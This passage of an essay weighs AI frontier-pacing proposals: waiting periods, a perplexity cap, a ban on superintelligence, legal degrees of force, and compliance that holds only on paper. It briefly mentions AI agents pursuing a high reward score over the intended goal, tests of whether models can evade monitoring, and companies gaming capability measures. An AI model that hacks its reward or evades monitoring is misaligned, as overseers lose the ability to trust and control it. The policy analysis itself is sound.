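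- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block training or release.
- Evaluators with the access of an employee would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait.
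- An agency would set capability thresholds with safety requirements, and block models that passed a threshold without meeting them, even if they posed no immediate danger.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the waiting rule on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

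Many people who want a slowdown find this far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that only six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks, and by the formula above they would delay progress by less than that. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that even the proposed legal wait would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubt that anyone can reliably judge models one at a time. They fear companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

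Others doubt the proposal because of who is making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for money is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the second essay, but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He proposes a sensible test, in which somebody writes the strong bill the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports it.

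Outsiders also can't check much of what Anthropic has done so far. Tech Trenches points out that only the company knew the original training date and only it decides when its security work is finished. Tech Trenches still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An existing law on a different subject made this safety claim more believable than an essay would have.

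Evaluators should eventually fill this gap, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law would have to specify which files evaluators can open, and companies will resist most over files that reveal how they train their models.

### A limit on capability

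OpenAI's plan began with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on limits they won't cross until people can monitor AI behaviour better, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

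Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has N tokens and the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining.

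A single number is much easier to check than a promise of "robust" safeguards. But Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures for OpenAI's own models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of ability.

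| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate any measure that restricts them, and to do more reinforcement learning instead. More reinforcement learning could make models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach an agent to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

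Kaplan would combine several checks: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up research, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period before internal use. The combination would be harder to game, but it would also give companies more to dispute, since a company could pass four checks and contest the fifth.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, so the model would look very weak even though it was still capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle with a subtler one, or with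 a company that had changed its training method for honest reasons.

They also worry that if companies keep finding better training methods that go unused while the limit holds, whoever breaks it or steals the methods can catch up very quickly. They still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges it, because a weak standard can be improved and a delay is still useful. Pachocki's proposal has no such judge, and it doesn't specify what the monitoring milestone is or how to measure it. Altman and Brockman don't add a number or an enforcer.

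### A ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet department had rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also supervise removing dangerous abilities and destroying any superintelligence.

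A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be forcibly dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a punishment the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it is unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced it and President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, which makes some safety law more likely, though not necessarily this one.

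The definition is a serious practical problem. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks. A narrower definition would be fairer to developers but easier to evade, because a company could keep its system weak at a few tasks.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. A worldwide, verified ban would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz complains, with some justification, that Amodei has never said whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

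### Degrees of force

A mandate can be anything from a duty to publish a document to a prison sentence. Five degrees cover most proposals.

| Degree | What the law does | When it acts | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes a company publish its plans or report accidents | After the company has decided | California's law on safety frameworks |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm it causes | After the harm | Negligence suits |
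| Audit | Lets an outsider check what the company does | While it is working | Evaluators inside companies |
| Licence | Makes a company wait for permission | Before training or release | Federal approval in the Sanders-Casar bill |
| Prohibition | Forbids the activity | Before it starts | The ban on superintelligence |

Voluntary arrangements with the government rank just below disclosure in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that declines faces no penalty.

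Disclosure is enough when customers, journalists or employees can act on what they learn. Liability works for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford, such as a leaked file, but it does much less about a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with every safety rule, but says liability alone can't ensure safety.

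Audits make lighter penalties effective because they raise the chance of being caught. Suppose a company gains $50 million by secretly skipping a waiting period. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $500 million to deter it. If evaluators raise that chance to 80 percent, a $63 million fine is enough. Lawmakers who can't agree on large penalties can get the same deterrence from better inspection.

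Licences are for irreversible mistakes, such as letting a model be stolen, because fines and lawsuits can't undo them. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which studies cases where people held back from a tempting technology, notes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. Nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. A licensing agency will therefore tend towards refusal, which is a reason to reserve licences for a few very capable models.

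Prohibition makes sense only where no known safeguard is good enough. Amodei and the sponsors of the ban disagree mainly about whether that condition holds. He thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, while the sponsors think nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people.

### How company frameworks became law

Lawmakers usually start with something the industry already does. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less and builds on the frameworks that companies had published voluntarily.

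Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though the final law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

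The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how a company can comply by writing a safety framework, evaluating its models and bringing in outside evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine large providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the same limit as for unmarked AI content.

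The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example, a new model earned $5 million a day more than the one it replaced, so the profit from releasing it early would cover a $1 million fine in under five hours. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, a fine of 3 percent of sales would be $1.5 billion, or 300 days of those extra earnings.

These laws turn a pledge into a duty, but California and New York let each company write most of the duty itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company will write one document for the law and keep another for real use. A company has reason to do this because the state can punish it for breaking the legal document. The voluntary one can be more ambitious, but the company can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did when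 it dropped its promise to pause.

The computing threshold is also becoming outdated. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and many used far less. If that figure includes everything the laws count, most of these models fall below the threshold in California and New York, even though some of them are more capable than any model that existed when legislators set it.

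### The case against force

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's plan imposes fixed costs that large laboratories can afford and small developers can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An evaluation team that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, and 25 percent of the revenue of a startup with $20 million.

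A threshold that exempts small companies largely answers this, so the dispute becomes where to set it. Hot Air, which is hostile to Anthropic, complains that a draft bill the company circulated set the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the state thresholds, and says that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10²⁷ is too high for most Claude models. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of the models that matter, but also more small developers. Adding a revenue test, as California does for its main duties, protects small companies better than changing the computing threshold. But a small company could still build something dangerous, and safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

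Hot Air also objects that Anthropic and its allies have funded most of the organisations able to evaluate frontier models. It makes the point crudely, but any industry with few experts has this problem. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce it.

Opponents of the ban fear concentrated power more than capture. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that one cabinet department would decide which advanced systems may proceed, and that politicians could use those decisions for their own ends. For instance, a president could approve a friendly company's model in a week and keep a critic's under review for a year. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make this harder, but a department with the power to dissolve companies would still attract people who wanted to misuse it.

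Rules in one country may also move the work elsewhere. Hot Air points out that American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, which released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Sanders replies that the United States negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. But those treaties depended on each side being able to count the other's missiles, which are easier to count than training runs.

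ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this objection with numbers. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and the gap would be about 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. They learn partly by distilling American models and partly by waiting for American data and methods to become cheap. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

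A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the lead is seven months of progress at today's pace.

| | Chinese progress stays the same | Chinese progress slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| American progress halves | Lead lasts 14 months | Lead lasts 28 months |
| American progress stops | Lead lasts 7 months | Lead lasts about 9 months |

It therefore seems that the United States could keep its lead if it alone slowed down for a year or so, but not if it alone adopted a permanent ban. The estimates are uncertain, partly because Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that holds, Chinese developers will depend less on American releases, and holding back a release will slow them less. Amodei wants Congress to tighten controls on the export of AI chips at the same time, which would lengthen the lead in every row of the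 table.

### Restraint without a ban

Things other than force have held technologies back. AI Impacts summarises Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of three technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all, despite benefits worth billions or trillions of dollars.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. No government or company has deployed it, and for years scientists hardly studied it because climate researchers and activists disapproved. The taboo broke when the editor of a leading climate journal defied it, and the number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents of experiments also argued that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, but their opposition was one reason the evidence was missing.

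Safety rules can restrain a technology by making it expensive, as happened with nuclear power. Italy banned it, but the United States mostly regulated it, and safety rules made plants there ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, learned less about building them cheaply, and had even less reason to build more. AI Impacts regards the American rules as gravely mistaken, because nuclear power could have replaced coal and saved lives. The case is evidence that restraint can last for decades and that people can restrain the wrong technology.

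In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives. No company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines after ordinary trials. The ethics boards that review medical research were wary of challenge trials, and a company that bypassed the boards would have lost its standing among doctors.

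Of the three cases, only geoengineering comes close to being restrained by norms alone. In the other two, people obeyed regulators partly because they thought it shameful not to. A law against reckless AI development would be much stronger if engineers thought it shameful to break it, and employees who publicly support limits may be starting to create such a norm. Amodei describes a milder form of social pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

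AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect norms to achieve less in AI. Geoengineering researchers were few and had not yet built careers on the subject, whereas AI already employs a great many people. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one updating a search engine. And if a single system could cause a global disaster, partial success like that of nuclear regulation would not be enough.

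The largest doubt about the three cases is whether any company had as much to gain as AI companies expect to. Most of the benefits of geoengineering, nuclear power and faster vaccines would have gone to the public, so no company gave up a trillion dollars by holding back. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, so the three cases are weak evidence that one would give up a profitable model merely because its peers disapproved.

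### When people obey only on paper

Even a well-aimed mandate can fail, and a careful test in surgery shows how. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming that staff have the right patient and have given antibiotics on time. The team goes through the list aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

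In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. From 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted a checklist.

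| | Eight trial hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the small fall in deaths could easily be chance. The study was large enough to detect an effect like the trial's, which would have meant about 350 fewer deaths in the later period, but there were only about 60 fewer.

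Part of the contrast may come from the trial. It had no comparison group, staff knew they were being observed, and hospitals with high death rates had more room to improve. But the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested a simpler explanation for Ontario's results, that many teams did not really use the checklist. The trial hospitals had local leaders who trained the teams and taught them to stop and talk. Ontario's hospitals had to report the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist, and a nurse can tick 19 boxes in a few seconds while the surgeon keeps operating.

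AI rules that require a risk report or a named safety officer invite the same response. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. For the waiting rule, an inspector could instead check the computing logs for randomly chosen days of the waiting period to see which models the researchers ran. If a company broke a 14-day rule on five of the days, an inspector would catch it about 77 percent of the time by checking three days and about 97 percent of the time by checking six.
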